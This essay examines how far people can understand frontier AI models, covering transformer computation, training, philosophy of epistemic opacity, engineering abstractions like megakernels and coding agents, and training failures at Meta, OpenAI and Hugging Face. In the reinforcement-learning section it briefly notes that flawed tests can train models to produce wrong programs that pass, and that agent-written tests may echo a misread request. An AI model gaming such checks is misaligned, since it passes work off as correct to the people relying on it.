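# Can anyone still follow how frontier AI models work? Human understanding of model internals and engineering

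## What there is to understand in a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Nearly all are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. To build one, a company chooses a design, writes software to run it on many chips, and runs that software over trillions of words of text. This process, called training, produces a file of numbers called weights, which determine how the model answers. People write the software, but the training process sets the weights through a very large number of small adjustments.

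Whether anyone can follow how such a model works therefore depends on the part in question and on what following it would let a person do.

### How a transformer computes

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, with a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German. A table of weights turns each token into a vector, which is a list of 512 numbers in the paper's standard model. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer rewrites every vector in two steps.

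The first step, attention, moves information between tokens. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three matrices of weights, which gives three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. It scores the token's query against the keys of the tokens it may look at (in a program that writes text, itself and the earlier ones), turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and averages the values in those proportions. With all the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and d_k standing for the length of a key, the formula is

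Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

where softmax is the function that turns scores into shares. In a sentence that mentions a river and then a bank, the vector for "bank" can in this way pick up something from "river". The second step, the feed-forward step, treats each token separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, sets the negative results to zero, and multiplies by another:

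FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

After the last layer, one more multiplication and a softmax give every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again. The numbers in the matrices are the weights, and they stay the same for every input. The vectors and attention shares are activations, which the network computes separately for each text.

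That layout is still in use. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes V4-Pro, a model with 61 layers and vectors of 7,168 numbers. Most of its attention works on compressed text, with 4 or 128 tokens merged into one entry, so that the model can take in a million tokens at once. In place of a single feed-forward block, each layer has 384 "experts" and a router that sends each token to six of them, plus one expert that all tokens share. That makes 23,424 routed experts across the 61 layers. The model has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them to process each token. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro was three to six months behind the frontier on reasoning, but the companies ahead of it publish far less about their designs.

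### How training sets the weights

The weights begin as random numbers. In pretraining, the software feeds in text, and at each position the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss measures how badly it did over T tokens:

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Calculus then gives the direction in which changing each weight would lower the loss, and a program called an optimiser moves the weights slightly in that direction. People never choose the values of individual weights. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, with at most 94.4 million in each update, so training took at least about 350,000 updates.

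A pretrained model continues text, but it is not yet a useful assistant. DeepSeek next trained a separate specialist model for each of several domains, including mathematics, coding and work as an agent (a model that acts over many steps, running code and using tools). Each specialist first learned to imitate good examples. It was then trained by reinforcement learning, in which it wrote several answers to a problem, a checker scored them, and the optimiser made answers like the higher-scoring ones more probable. When no simple test could determine whether an answer was good, the model itself graded the answer against a rubric. Finally, DeepSeek trained a single model to match the specialists' probabilities on text that the single model had written.

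Serving means running the finished model for users. The weights no longer change, but a lot of software surrounds them. For instance, this software stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. *DeepSeek-V4* describes three ways to handle disk storage for part of that store, ranging from saving all of that part to saving none of it and recomputing it.

### The design, the code, the weights and the records

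A person might follow, or fail to follow, four different things here.

The design consists of the architecture and the training recipe: the formulas above, the number of layers, the mix of data, the size of the updates, and the rewards. DeepSeek's design takes up only part of a report of a few dozen pages, and a design need not get longer as the model gets larger. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) compares the configuration of Kimi K3, a model of 2.8 trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with that of an earlier Moonshot model 58 times smaller, and finds the same pattern of attention layers in both. Anyone who had learned the smaller model's design therefore already knew a fair part of the larger one's. But someone can know a design without knowing why it works. For example, Vaswani and colleagues only suspected that dividing by √d_k in the attention formula helps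 because large scores would otherwise leave training with almost no slope to follow.

The code is the software that implements the design for training and serving. At the lowest level, it includes kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on a chip. Two teams could write quite different code for the same design. The weights are the product of training. The records include logs of training runs, transcripts of agents at work, and chains of thought, the text in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

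Outsiders often have one of these but lack another. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) reports experiments on OpenAI's GPT-5. The researchers could collect as many answers as they liked, but they could not state the model's size, architecture or full training data because OpenAI has not disclosed them. By contrast, anyone can download all 2.8 trillion weights of *Kimi K3*, and the model returns its written reasoning with each answer. Even when the weights are public, part of the design is usually missing. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the data recipe required by the standard definition of open source. Some releases are more complete. Nvidia, for example, published the training data and recipe of its 550-billion-weight model along with the weights, according to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

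Some of this ignorance comes from secrecy, and a company could end that part by publishing. The philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, sets secrecy aside and asks what remains unclear to skilled people who have the whole system in front of them. Laboratory staff face this harder problem. An engineer who chose the number of experts and tuned the router can know the whole design and still not know why the model gets a particular question wrong.

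### Predicting, explaining and repairing

"Understanding" also covers several abilities. One is predicting what the system will do with inputs nobody has tried. Another is explaining which parts or causes produced a behaviour, well enough to tell what would have happened had they been different. A third is repairing a fault by finding and changing what is responsible for it, while keeping the rest working. Creel lists much the same aims when she describes what scientists want from their computing systems.

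Engineers can roughly locate a fault and repair it without being able to explain it fully, so these kinds of understanding don't form a sequence with repair as the last step. While training V4, DeepSeek's engineers ran into loss spikes, sudden jumps in the loss that can ruin a run. Going back to an earlier saved state helped only for a while. The engineers traced the spikes to extreme values in the expert layers, which the router seemed to make worse. They then chose each token's experts using slightly older weights than the rest of the network was using. They also limited certain activations inside the layers, holding one set to the range from −10 to 10 and capping another at 10. Both changes worked, but the report leaves the question of why to future research.

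Researchers can also understand why a model makes a mistake without knowing which parts of it to change. Creel describes how Google researchers in 2015 generated the pictures that an image classifier most strongly labelled "dumbbell". Many of the dumbbells included an arm. The likely cause was easy to see, since the training photographs had probably often shown someone lifting the weight. It was much less clear which of the network's units to alter, because each responded to a slightly different fragment of the picture. Creel writes that researchers with this kind of problem usually retrain the network on better pictures rather than modify the existing one.

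Prediction without explanation is the most common case. LIME, a method from 2016, takes one decision of an opaque classifier and fits a short rule, such as "sneeze, headache, no fatigue: flu", that mimics the classifier on similar cases. A doctor can use the rule to predict the classifier's decisions in those cases, but the classifier reached its decision by weighing hundreds or thousands of small factors, not by computing the rule. Creel still counts LIME as a real gain in transparency, which seems right as long as nobody takes the rule to be how the classifier works.

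### Opaque to whom?

Philosophers usually call this problem epistemic opacity. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Paul Humphreys, 2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person X at time t if X does not know, at t, all of its epistemically relevant elements. The process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys wrote the definition for computer simulations, but it also applies to frontier models.

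Opacity is relative to a person and a time, which people tend to forget when they say that "nobody understands" AI. Code may be opaque to an executive but clear to the engineer who wrote it, and may become opaque to that engineer too after a year of other people's edits. What counts as "relevant" also depends on the person and their purpose. Humphreys gives the example of a step in a proof that one mathematician needs and another finds too trivial to mention. Someone who only wants to know whether a model will fit on a given machine can ignore almost everything inside it.

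X might also be a team. In 2017 two people came close to knowing the transformer's whole design and code between them. A footnote in the transformer paper credits Ashish Vaswani with crucial involvement in every aspect of the work and calls Noam Shazeer "the other person involved in nearly every detail". The paper has only some examples of what the trained weights had come to do, and a remark that many attention heads seem to respond to the structure of sentences. Nobody on a larger project knows as large a share of the design and code as Vaswani and Shazeer did. The team may still know the system collectively, if each part has someone who knows it and colleagues can find that person and put the pieces together. Humphreys distinguishes this ordinary division of labour from the opacity he has in mind, in which no individual or group of humans can follow the computation.

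Even code that people wrote line by line can contain errors that a whole profession has missed. Creel describes how scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, computed the same quantity with two standard software packages and, by comparing the results, found coding errors that cosmologists had not known about. Scholars disagree about how far such opacity is inevitable. *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt* attributes it to developers neglecting good software engineering, not to human limits. For code, this is a fair challenge to Humphreys, since better tests and cleaner structure do make programs easier to follow. It has much less force for weights, because developers don't write them.

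Creel proposes dividing transparency into three kinds. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a system carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened in a particular run, with its hardware and inputs. She argues that a person can have any one without the others.

These kinds of transparency mostly match the four objects. Structural transparency concerns the code. Run transparency requires records, as well as facts about the machine and the data. A chain of thought doesn't fit neatly here, because it is a product of the run and may not show how the run went. Creel notes that functional transparency has two parts, because a machine-learning system contains both a learning algorithm and an algorithm produced by training. The learning algorithm is part of the design, and its makers know it well. The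 trained algorithm is in the weights, and a person who has them could in principle trace every unit's response to an input and still not know how the responses combine to produce the answer. Humphreys later called the opacity of deep networks "representational opacity". *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) explains that, as a result, no one can tell how the network represents the thing it makes predictions about.

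### Reading the weights one by one

At one weight a second, day and night, a person would need about 47 years to read the 1.5 billion weights of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights and would take about 12,800 years. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take about 50,700 years and Kimi K3 about 88,700. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton proposed, as one test of transparency, that a human should be able to step through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. At one active weight a second, stepping through the calculations for a single token of V4-Pro's output would take about 1,550 years.

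The time it would take to read every weight is a less important obstacle than the fact that a weight has no meaning by itself. Some 12,800 people could divide up Llama 3.1 and finish reading it in a year, but the group would understand the model no better than before. What a weight does depends on the weights it works with, and a reader who takes them one at a time can't see how they work together. In the feed-forward formula above, for example, one can reorder the columns of W₁, the entries of b₁ and the rows of W₂ in the same way and get exactly the same output for every input, although almost every number is now in a different place.

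Older software was different in this respect. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the advocacy website If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. The article argues that Deep Blue's engineers could have said what every number in the program meant, because they would not have added a part without knowing its purpose. This may slightly overstate what the engineers knew, but the contrast with a trained network is sound.

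Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) seem to argue the opposite in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, saying that learned models differ from classical ones only in size. They say a model's readability depends mainly on the form of its equations and hardly at all on the values in them. Newton's law of gravity, for example, is equally clear whatever the value of the gravitational constant. This works for a law with one constant, but a transformer with random weights has the same form as the trained model and produces gibberish, so the trained model's abilities must lie in the values. In a footnote, Gambhir and colleagues exclude models with so many parameters that each model becomes a physical system in its own right, and frontier models seem to be such models.

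Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a similar problem. If a computer tracked every molecule in a glass of water, Weinberg wrote, "all you would have would be a mountain of computer tape", and nothing on the tape would be marked as temperature or turbulence. Physicists already had those concepts, but researchers are still looking for the equivalents for the inside of a trained network. These include features (patterns of activation that stand for something identifiable) and circuits (connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation). Some mathematical work suggests that no description in such terms could cover a large network completely.

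## How practitioners' working level has changed since 2017

The two transformers that Vaswani and colleagues trained in 2017 had 65 million and 213 million weights. Each was trained on a single machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs), the smaller for 12 hours and the larger for three and a half days. Nobody could read those weights and say what they meant, but the people who worked on the code could understand it. They had written it themselves, and some of them then replaced it with a better version. Since then, practitioners have put more and more software between themselves and the chips. Most of these layers let people ignore something they used to have to know, and most also created details that someone else had to learn.

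### A language model in 600 lines

The design needs little code. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, writes small programs that train language models. One of them, *nanoGPT*, is about 600 lines of Python (Willison, 2023), split about evenly between a file that defines the model and a file that trains it. A competent programmer could read both files in an afternoon. The program can reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, in about four days on eight GPUs.

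The files are short because most of the code they run is in PyTorch, a software library. Another of Karpathy's programs, llm.c, trains the same GPT-2 without PyTorch. It has about 4,000 lines of C and CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming GPUs (Willison, 2024). A third, nanochat, adds the later training stages and the web page that turn a model into a chatbot. It has around 8,000 lines (Willison, 2025). Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) trains a model in 200 lines of Python with no libraries. The model has 4,192 weights and learns to generate made-up names such as "karia".

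Karpathy says of those 200 lines that "everything else is just efficiency". This is right about the design, since the code includes attention, the feed-forward step, the loss and the optimiser. But efficiency takes up much of the work at a company training a large model. Karpathy writes that optimisation becomes its own discipline at scale, and that one wrong detail can waste millions of dollars of computing.

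Readable code also doesn't always show what the hardware does with it. In a February 2023 post that Willison quotes, Karpathy reports that the most dramatic speed-up to nanoGPT up to then, about 25%, came from raising the vocabulary size from 50,257 to 50,304, the nearest multiple of 64. The 47 extra entries stand for no token, but with the new size the chip used a different kernel that kept more of its processors busy. Someone reading that line of nanoGPT would have to know about the underlying kernels to understand why the number matters.

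### Derivatives without calculus

Training requires the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight. Researchers once worked out the formulas for a new network by hand and then programmed them, although automatic differentiation software could already do this. Baydin and Pearlmutter (2015) reported in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* that machine learning had lacked general-purpose tools for automatic differentiation, and that the two fields had until very recently been largely unaware of each other.

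Automatic differentiation records every elementary operation in a calculation and how much its output would change if each input changed slightly. It then works backwards from the loss, multiplying these rates of change along each path and adding the products. In one of Karpathy's examples, a = 2, b = 3 and L = ab + a. The path through the product contributes b, which is 3, and the direct path contributes 1, so ∂L/∂a = 4. Raising a by 0.001 therefore raises L by about 0.004. microgpt implements all of this in a few dozen lines of code.

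PyTorch (Paszke, Lerer and colleagues, 2019) does the same for large arrays of numbers on GPUs. A researcher writes the forward calculation in Python and calls one function to get all the derivatives. Most of PyTorch itself is written in C++ (*Symbolic Techniques for Deep Learning*, 2020), but its users rarely need to look at that part. They can try a new kind of layer in an hour without doing any calculus. They still have to think about memory, because the backward pass needs activations from the forward pass. In a large model, these take up so much room that engineers must decide which ones to keep and which to discard and recompute.

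### Splitting a model across chips

Engineers divide a model's training among GPUs in several ways, often all at once. In data parallelism, each GPU has a full copy of the model and processes a different share of the text, and the GPUs average their derivatives before each update. PyTorch hides nearly all of this process from the programmer. The notes in *REPO · NANOGPT* list data parallelism as one feature of nanoGPT's 336-line training file, alongside reduced-precision arithmetic and saving the model to disk.

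When a model is too large for one GPU, engineers have to split it across several. Pipeline parallelism puts the first layers on one group of GPUs, the next layers on another, and so on. Engineers also divide each batch of text into small pieces that pass through the groups one after another, because otherwise most groups would sit idle. Tensor parallelism puts half of a single matrix on one GPU and half on another. A speaker on the podcast quoted in Latent Space's *Megakernels are so dead and so back* explains that this is difficult because the softmax in attention needs a complete row of scores, so the two GPUs have to exchange partial results before either can continue, however good the code on each one is.

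A researcher who only wants to change the data or the loss can leave splitting the model across chips to a library. Someone else still has to decide how many parts to split it into along each dimension, and the best choice depends on each chip's memory and the speed of the connections between chips. This problem hardly existed in 2017 for a model trained on one machine with eight GPUs.

Mixture-of-experts routing lets model designers add weights without using all of them on every token, but it made practitioners' work harder. It added to what they have to know and removed almost nothing. With 256 experts spread over 64 GPUs, each GPU holds four, and every token has to travel to the GPUs that hold its chosen experts and back. The router chooses experts while the model is running, so no one knows in advance how many tokens will arrive at each GPU.

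Libraries were meant to hide this complexity, and Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, used one called MegaBlocks. Stuart Sul, an engineer there, and his colleagues found that the mixture-of-experts layer took nearly 53% of the time in the forward pass and 27% in the backward pass, so they rewrote the layer from scratch without CUDA libraries. *Mixture-of-Kittens*, published by Sul, Brown and colleagues in August 2026, presents a further rewrite that handles all of the layer's computation and communication in one kernel.

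They had to settle questions that a user of MegaBlocks would never have faced. One was whether the GPU holding a token should push it to the destination GPU or the destination GPU should pull it. Pushing is the usual choice and involves less overhead. Nvidia doesn't disclose the protocol of the links between its GPUs, so the engineers measured the traffic. To deliver 131 kilobytes, pushing moved about 160 kilobytes and pulling moved 172. But pulling spread the overhead across both directions of the link, and it made up to 29% better use of the links when some experts were busier than others. It also needed a simpler schedule and cut the delay in signalling the tokens' arrival from 103 microseconds to 18. The kernel therefore pulls tokens to the experts and pushes the results back.

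### Fewer bits, faster kernels

Microgpt uses ordinary Python, which stores each number in 64 bits. Large models train with 16 or even 8 bits per number, which saves memory and time. Libraries and chips do the conversions, so the formulas in the model's code can stay the same, but engineers have to learn which parts of a model tolerate the rounding. Cursor trains its models mainly in an 8-bit format. Sul and colleagues kept the shared expert, which every token uses, in 16 bits because they found that its precision affected training stability, though a reader couldn't infer this from the layer's formula.

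Rounding can also make the same program give different results on two runs. Computers get slightly different sums when they add the same rounded numbers in a different order, and the chip may schedule the work differently each time. Sul and colleagues fixed the order of every operation so that the same input always gives exactly the same output, partly to help with reinforcement learning.

Researchers also no longer have to decide which operations to merge, because compilers now do it. A neural network compiler reads a PyTorch program and generates kernels for it, merging neighbouring operations so that intermediate results don't have to go out to memory and back. Researchers may still need to find out how much faster the code could run than the compiler's version, and the difference can be large.

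*Look Ma, No Bubbles!* (Spector, Juravsky and colleagues, 2025), from Stanford University's Hazy Research group, found that two popular programs for running models used at most half of the chip's memory bandwidth when running a small Llama model for a single user. The model's 1.24 billion weights take up 2.48 gigabytes and the chip can read 3.35 terabytes a second, so it could in principle run the model about 1,350 times a second. But the software ran about a hundred small kernels one after another, and much of the loss came from the chip standing partly idle between them. With seven kernels in each of 16 layers and an optimistic 5 microseconds lost per kernel, the limit falls to about 770 runs a second.

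Spector and colleagues merged the whole forward pass into one "megakernel". It used 78% of the bandwidth and ran almost 2.5 times as fast as one of the two programs and over 1.5 times as fast as the other, although both used PyTorch's compiler.

The megakernel is faster, but it lacks a guarantee that ordinary kernels have. When a program launches an ordinary kernel, CUDA ensures that all its inputs are ready, but it doesn't do this for the operations inside a megakernel. Its programmers therefore set up counters in the GPU's memory. Every operation adds one to a counter when it finishes, and an operation that depends on others waits until the right counters reach their targets. If a programmer gets a counter wrong, an operation may read half-finished data (a race) or wait forever (a deadlock).

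To manage this, Hazy Research built an abstraction, a small interpreter that runs on the GPU. It supports seven kinds of instruction, all written to one template with slots for loading, computing and storing. A Python program plans in advance which instructions each processor on the chip will carry out. The interpreter also divides each processor's fast memory into 13 pages that instructions request and release, so the weights for the next instruction can start loading before the current one ends. The group soon reused the design for a workload with many users in *We Bought the Whole GPU* (2025) and across several GPUs in *How Many Llamas Can Dance in the Span of a Kernel?* (2025). The design was attractive partly because people could do much of the scheduling without being CUDA experts.

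### Scoring answers instead of writing them

With reinforcement learning, people no longer have to supply good answers, only a way to score the model's attempts. A team can therefore train a model on problems that none of them can solve, as long as they can check a solution.

The checking takes place in an environment, a program in which the model acts and receives a score. For an agent, the environment may include a simulated computer, tools and a set of tests. Latent Space reports that Liquid AI trained a model with 2.6 billion weights inside three existing agent programs, running each attempt in a separate sandbox and rewarding the outcome. Someone who knows the design might know that the model is rewarded when the tests pass, but they'd have to know the tests to know what the training encourages. If a test accepts a wrong program, training makes similar wrong programs more likely.

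Sometimes another model does the scoring, or the model being trained scores itself, as when DeepSeek's model graded its own answers against a rubric. People can read the rubric, but how the model applies it depends on the weights. Part of the training recipe has then moved from the readable design into the weights, which people find hardest to follow.

### An abstraction built and deleted

By 2026 agents were writing many of the kernels. In August, Sul and Chris Ré described in *Retire the Abstractions* how this had changed their work. Both had worked on the 2025 megakernel, and they recall that such kernels were miserable to write, with complex data structures, deeply nested control flow, and synchronisation at every level from single threads to whole GPUs. "We couldn't hold it in our heads," they write, so they built a layer of abstraction, as computer scientists have done for 70 years.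 Even then they struggled with races and deadlocks for a couple of months.

This year they wrote a megakernel for mixture-of-experts layers, evidently Mixture-of-Kittens, and deleted the abstraction. With agents' help, they could write code for the target machine directly.

How much the agents could do depended on the task. Writing a fast matrix multiplication, which experts could already do without an abstraction, was close to automatic. A person still had to tell the agent which low-level instructions to use and how to divide the work among groups of threads. No agent could produce a megakernel from a single prompt. But Sul and Ré could now describe the abstraction roughly and incompletely in the prompt, whereas the year before they had needed carefully designed C++ templates. They say the ideas mattered as much as before and were much easier to express.

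They think one job of an abstraction is to reduce how much people have to keep in mind, and that agents are now taking over that job. They expect the special-purpose languages built on top of CUDA to disappear next, probably in 2027, including their own ThunderKittens (which they still maintain). Some lower layer should be impossible to remove because it is purely a contract, but they can't yet tell which one. They also ask what a codebase is worth if a prompt can generate every layer of it. A prompt is vaguer than code, but it isn't tied to one language, one chip or one team's habits, so it carries over easily to a new setting if whoever reads it fills the gaps correctly. If code were generated this way, people would examine the specification and the tests, and treat the code as disposable.

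One of the three reasons Sul and Ré give for caution is that an abstraction also lets people share and review work. Ten teams using ThunderKittens all test the same basic operations and benefit from each other's findings. If each team generated its own megakernels instead, each would have a separate set of problems.

They also stress the need for an oracle, the programmers' term for an independent way to tell whether a result is correct. When they deleted their framework, they kept slower reference programs to compare against, limits on acceptable numerical error, and their own sense of what a healthy timing chart looks like. They ask who writes the tests and what checks those tests. Their rule is to remove a layer only once there is an oracle that still works without it, and to keep the layer wherever nobody knows what the oracle would be.

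Finally, they call themselves "a single, biased sample". They knew the field deeply before they had agents, partly from building the abstraction they later deleted. They can't say whether an agent would teach someone who has never written a kernel, the way an abstraction does. Cursor sells coding agents, which gives Sul a further bias that they don't mention.

Sul and colleagues worked out a rule that the number of tokens sent at a time should be large enough to give each matrix multiplication at least two full rounds of work on the chip. When they tested it with the layer sizes of a Kimi model, the running time fell from 5.98 milliseconds with 512 tokens to 3.43 with 2,560 and then levelled off, roughly where the rule had put the best value. Their prediction shows that they still understand the kernel's design, though it doesn't show that anyone knows every line of its code.

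Some engineers doubt that megakernels are worth understanding. In the Latent Space discussion, sceptics said that megakernels take months to write, that companies seldom use them in production, and that Nvidia's next chip, Rubin, removes much of the idle time they were meant to avoid. The sceptics may well be right about Rubin, and that would make some hard-won knowledge obsolete. Their other two objections look weaker now. Cursor trains its models on tens of thousands of GPUs with Mixture-of-Kittens, which sped up its training by 41%, and Cohere (2026) has built a full serving system around a megakernel. Agents have also made megakernels quicker to write.

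### Is an agent like a compiler?

Sul and Ré argue that programmers accepted this kind of opacity long ago. Few people write the machine instructions that their computers run. Compilers reorder and rewrite programs in ways that no one on a team could identify, and programmers accepted this because compilers were right more often than programmers were. On this view, an agent that turns a prompt into code differs from a compiler only in degree.

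The comparison with compilers leaves out the rules that fix what each program in a programming language means. A compiler has to produce machine code that follows those rules. If it doesn't, it has a bug, and a programmer can show this by pointing to the rules. A good compiler therefore works for every program in the language, and everyone who uses it helps find its remaining bugs. No such rules fix the meaning of a request like "write a fast mixture-of-experts kernel", which leaves open, for instance, how to round and what to do when one expert receives most of the tokens. The same agent could write two quite different programs on two days, and someone would have to check each of them.

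For kernels, a prompt and a reference program together come fairly close to a specification. The formula for an expert layer defines the right answer for any input, and a slow, simple program can compute it. Engineers can run this program on the same inputs as the fast kernel and compare the results. They have to allow for small rounding differences, but they already do that with compilers that merge or reorder operations.

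Even so, tests cover only the inputs and timings that someone has tried. A race may cause an error only when one processor happens to run late. CUDA's guarantee about inputs protects a chain of ordinary kernels on every run, while a megakernel relies only on its counters, all of which must be right. Because Mixture-of-Kittens has a fixed order of operations, any difference between two runs on the same input means something is wrong. Comparing runs won't reveal a mistake that happens every time, or one that depends on timing that never came up.

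So the analogy works best in the area where Sul and Ré work. It works much less well for, say, an environment that rewards helpful answers, because no slow, simple program can compute how helpful an answer is. If an agent wrote both that environment and its tests from the same vague request, the tests could easily repeat any misreading of the request.

### Specialisation and secrecy

Practitioners would know a smaller share of a frontier model than they did in 2017 even if their tools had stayed the same, because more people now divide the work. The transformer paper had eight authors, and its footnote gives them different jobs, such as Niki Parmar tuning and testing many variants and Llion Jones writing the first codebase. *Look Ma, No Bubbles!* also has eight authors, who worked on running one small existing model quickly. The PyTorch paper lists contributors from Facebook, Google, Twitter,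 Nvidia, two universities and some smaller companies, so no single laboratory employed them all. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 lists separate leads for throughput, software correctness and hardware correctness. Such lists are imperfect evidence because they record who was responsible for each part, not how much each person knew about the other parts. But they do show that companies no longer expect one or two people to be involved in nearly every detail.

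Secrecy is a separate cause. The GPT-4 report omitted the model's architecture, size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing competition and safety. Karpathy could write nanoGPT because OpenAI had published GPT-2's design and weights, but nobody outside the company could write the equivalent for GPT-4. Secrecy also affects toolmakers. When Sul and colleagues compared their kernel with public alternatives, they used the layer sizes of Kimi, GLM, Qwen and DeepSeek models, whose developers publish them.

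Cursor has put all of Mixture-of-Kittens online, but readers need to know how Nvidia's chips schedule work and move data in order to follow it. They also need 64 GPUs in a single rack to repeat the published measurements.

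## What training logs and fault reports show

Engineers can usually ignore the layers below the one they work on until something breaks there. A fault then tests how well they understand their own system, because they have to find out why it isn't doing what it should. Published accounts cover faults in chips, in code and in what a model has learned, and engineers' success in explaining them has varied widely by type.

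### Machines that break

Between November 2021 and January 2022, Meta used 992 GPUs to train OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion weights that it hoped would match OpenAI's GPT-3. Meta later released the on-call engineers' logbook from the run, which is 114 pages long according to Lockwood's *OPT-175B*. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts in two months. Each time, engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones and resumed from the last saved copy of the weights. Because more than 100 machines were replaced in all, Zhang, Roller and colleagues inferred that the job had also restarted itself at least 70 times. Lockwood estimates that the job was running only 52% to 59% of the time.

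Some of the trouble was in the training itself, where the loss at times diverged, rising instead of falling. The engineers found that they could go back to an earlier saved copy, make the updates smaller and carry on. They noticed that divergence coincided with very large activations in the last layer and the collapse of a scaling factor that protects small numbers from rounding, so they chose restart points where the factor was still at least 1 and the activations would soon settle. They also tried a simpler optimiser, but progress stalled and they switched back. They could treat the problem without fully explaining it, as DeepSeek's engineers did with their loss spikes four years later.

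By 2024 Meta had automated most of the work of restarting a stopped training run. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days of training the largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs. The job stopped 466 times, and 419 of those stops were unexpected, about one every three hours. Staff had to do significant work by hand only three times, and the run spent more than 90% of the time on useful training.

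Meta attributed about 78% of the 419 unexpected stops to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, and 54 of them, or 13%, to software bugs. Faulty GPUs caused 148 stops, which is 35.3% of the total, though the paper's table gives 30.1%. With that corrected, GPU problems of all kinds made up 64% of the stops, not the printed 58.7%. Only seven stops are categorized as "unknown", and all were timeouts in the library that moves data between GPUs.

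The Llama 3 run stopped every three hours mostly because it used so many chips, not because the system was out of control. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports that Bloom, an open model from 2022, had one or two GPU failures a week on 384 GPUs, or one for every 1,300 to 2,700 days of GPU time. The Llama 3 run had 268 GPU-related stops, or one for every 3,300 days of GPU time. Meta's chips were, if anything, more reliable than Bloom's, but Meta used 43 times as many.

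Meta's engineers could also explain some subtler effects. Training speed varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day, because midday heat affected how fast the chips ran. A single slow GPU can hold back thousands of others and look like a network problem. The engineers wrote tools that picked out the most suspicious connections, and checking a few of these was usually enough to find the slow GPU. Broken hardware is the easy case, though, because an engineer can replace a GPU without knowing what went wrong inside it.

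### Several symptoms, one line of code

When hardware fails this often, engineers can easily mistake a rare software bug for another bad chip. In a filmed discussion in April 2025 about training GPT-4.5, OpenAI's staff described a hard search for such a bug. It caused a crash only once in a hundred or a thousand training steps, and Lockwood's *GPT-4.5* quotes a remark from the discussion that this was "very easy to dismiss". The team had built tools to distinguish between hardware faults, corrupted data and bugs in their own code, and they kept searching for the cause.

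While training GPT-4.5, OpenAI's team had several open problems with symptoms that seemed unrelated. According to the quotations in Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, they voted on the most likely cause, and the right answer got the fewest votes. The cause was a bug in PyTorch's function for summing an array. OpenAI mostly used kernels written in Triton, a language for GPU programs, but used PyTorch for minor operations where speed hardly mattered. Someone reading the code noticed that the run was using a path that most people probably never reach. An engineer found the faulty line, the team shipped a fix, and the outstanding bugs went away.

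*Inside OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Pre-Training* (2025), an unsigned summary of the video, adds that the function accessed memory it shouldn't have when given certain rare data. This would explain the variety of symptoms, because the damage from such an error depends on what is stored in that part of the memory.

Judging by the vote, the people who knew the system best had a poor idea of where the fault was. Their ranking was reasonable, since many people use PyTorch to add numbers and seldom have reason to doubt the result. But once someone had read the right piece of code, the team could fix the problem completely without anyone needing to understand the whole training stack.

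The team also had trouble judging whether a run was healthy, which one member compared to reading tea leaves. A team member said that about half of the things that looked really bad turned out to be fine, and that the team would not be looking closely enough if the figure were lower.

GPT-4.5 took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort. In the same discussion, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked how small a team could now retrain GPT-4 from scratch. Alex Paino, who led machine learning for GPT-4.5, thought five to ten people could probably do it. They would rely on software that many others had written and debugged, so the estimate doesn't show how much each of them would understand. But it does suggest that a training run gets much easier to manage once a company has done a larger one. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, described GPT-4.5 itself as at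 the edge of what the team could keep up with on its existing software.

### Runs that go wrong without stopping

Engineers can miss a training fault that doesn't cause a crash. In 2025 Hugging Face, a company best known for hosting open models, was training SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights. After about a trillion tokens, the model was doing worse than expected, though nothing had crashed and it was still learning. Dobson writes in *What training a world-class LLM looks like* that the team caught the problem only because they were rigorously comparing the model's progress.

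The cause was a mistake in tensor parallelism, the method of splitting a single matrix across several GPUs. *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (jianyuh, 2025) explains that every GPU in a group had used the same random seed to set its starting weights, when each should have had its own. Two parts of a feed-forward layer that start with the same weights compute the same outputs and get the same updates, so they can stay identical and waste part of the layer. The fix only required adding each GPU's position in the group to the seed, but it could not repair the weights the team had already trained, so they restarted the run from the beginning.

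The same team had an easier time with a drop in training speed because they could measure it directly, whereas noticing the effect of the seeds required knowing how good the model should have been by then. The slowdown continued after they moved the data to local storage. They traced it to the program that feeds in text, which was building an index that grew with the number of training steps, and the speed recovered when they switched to another program.

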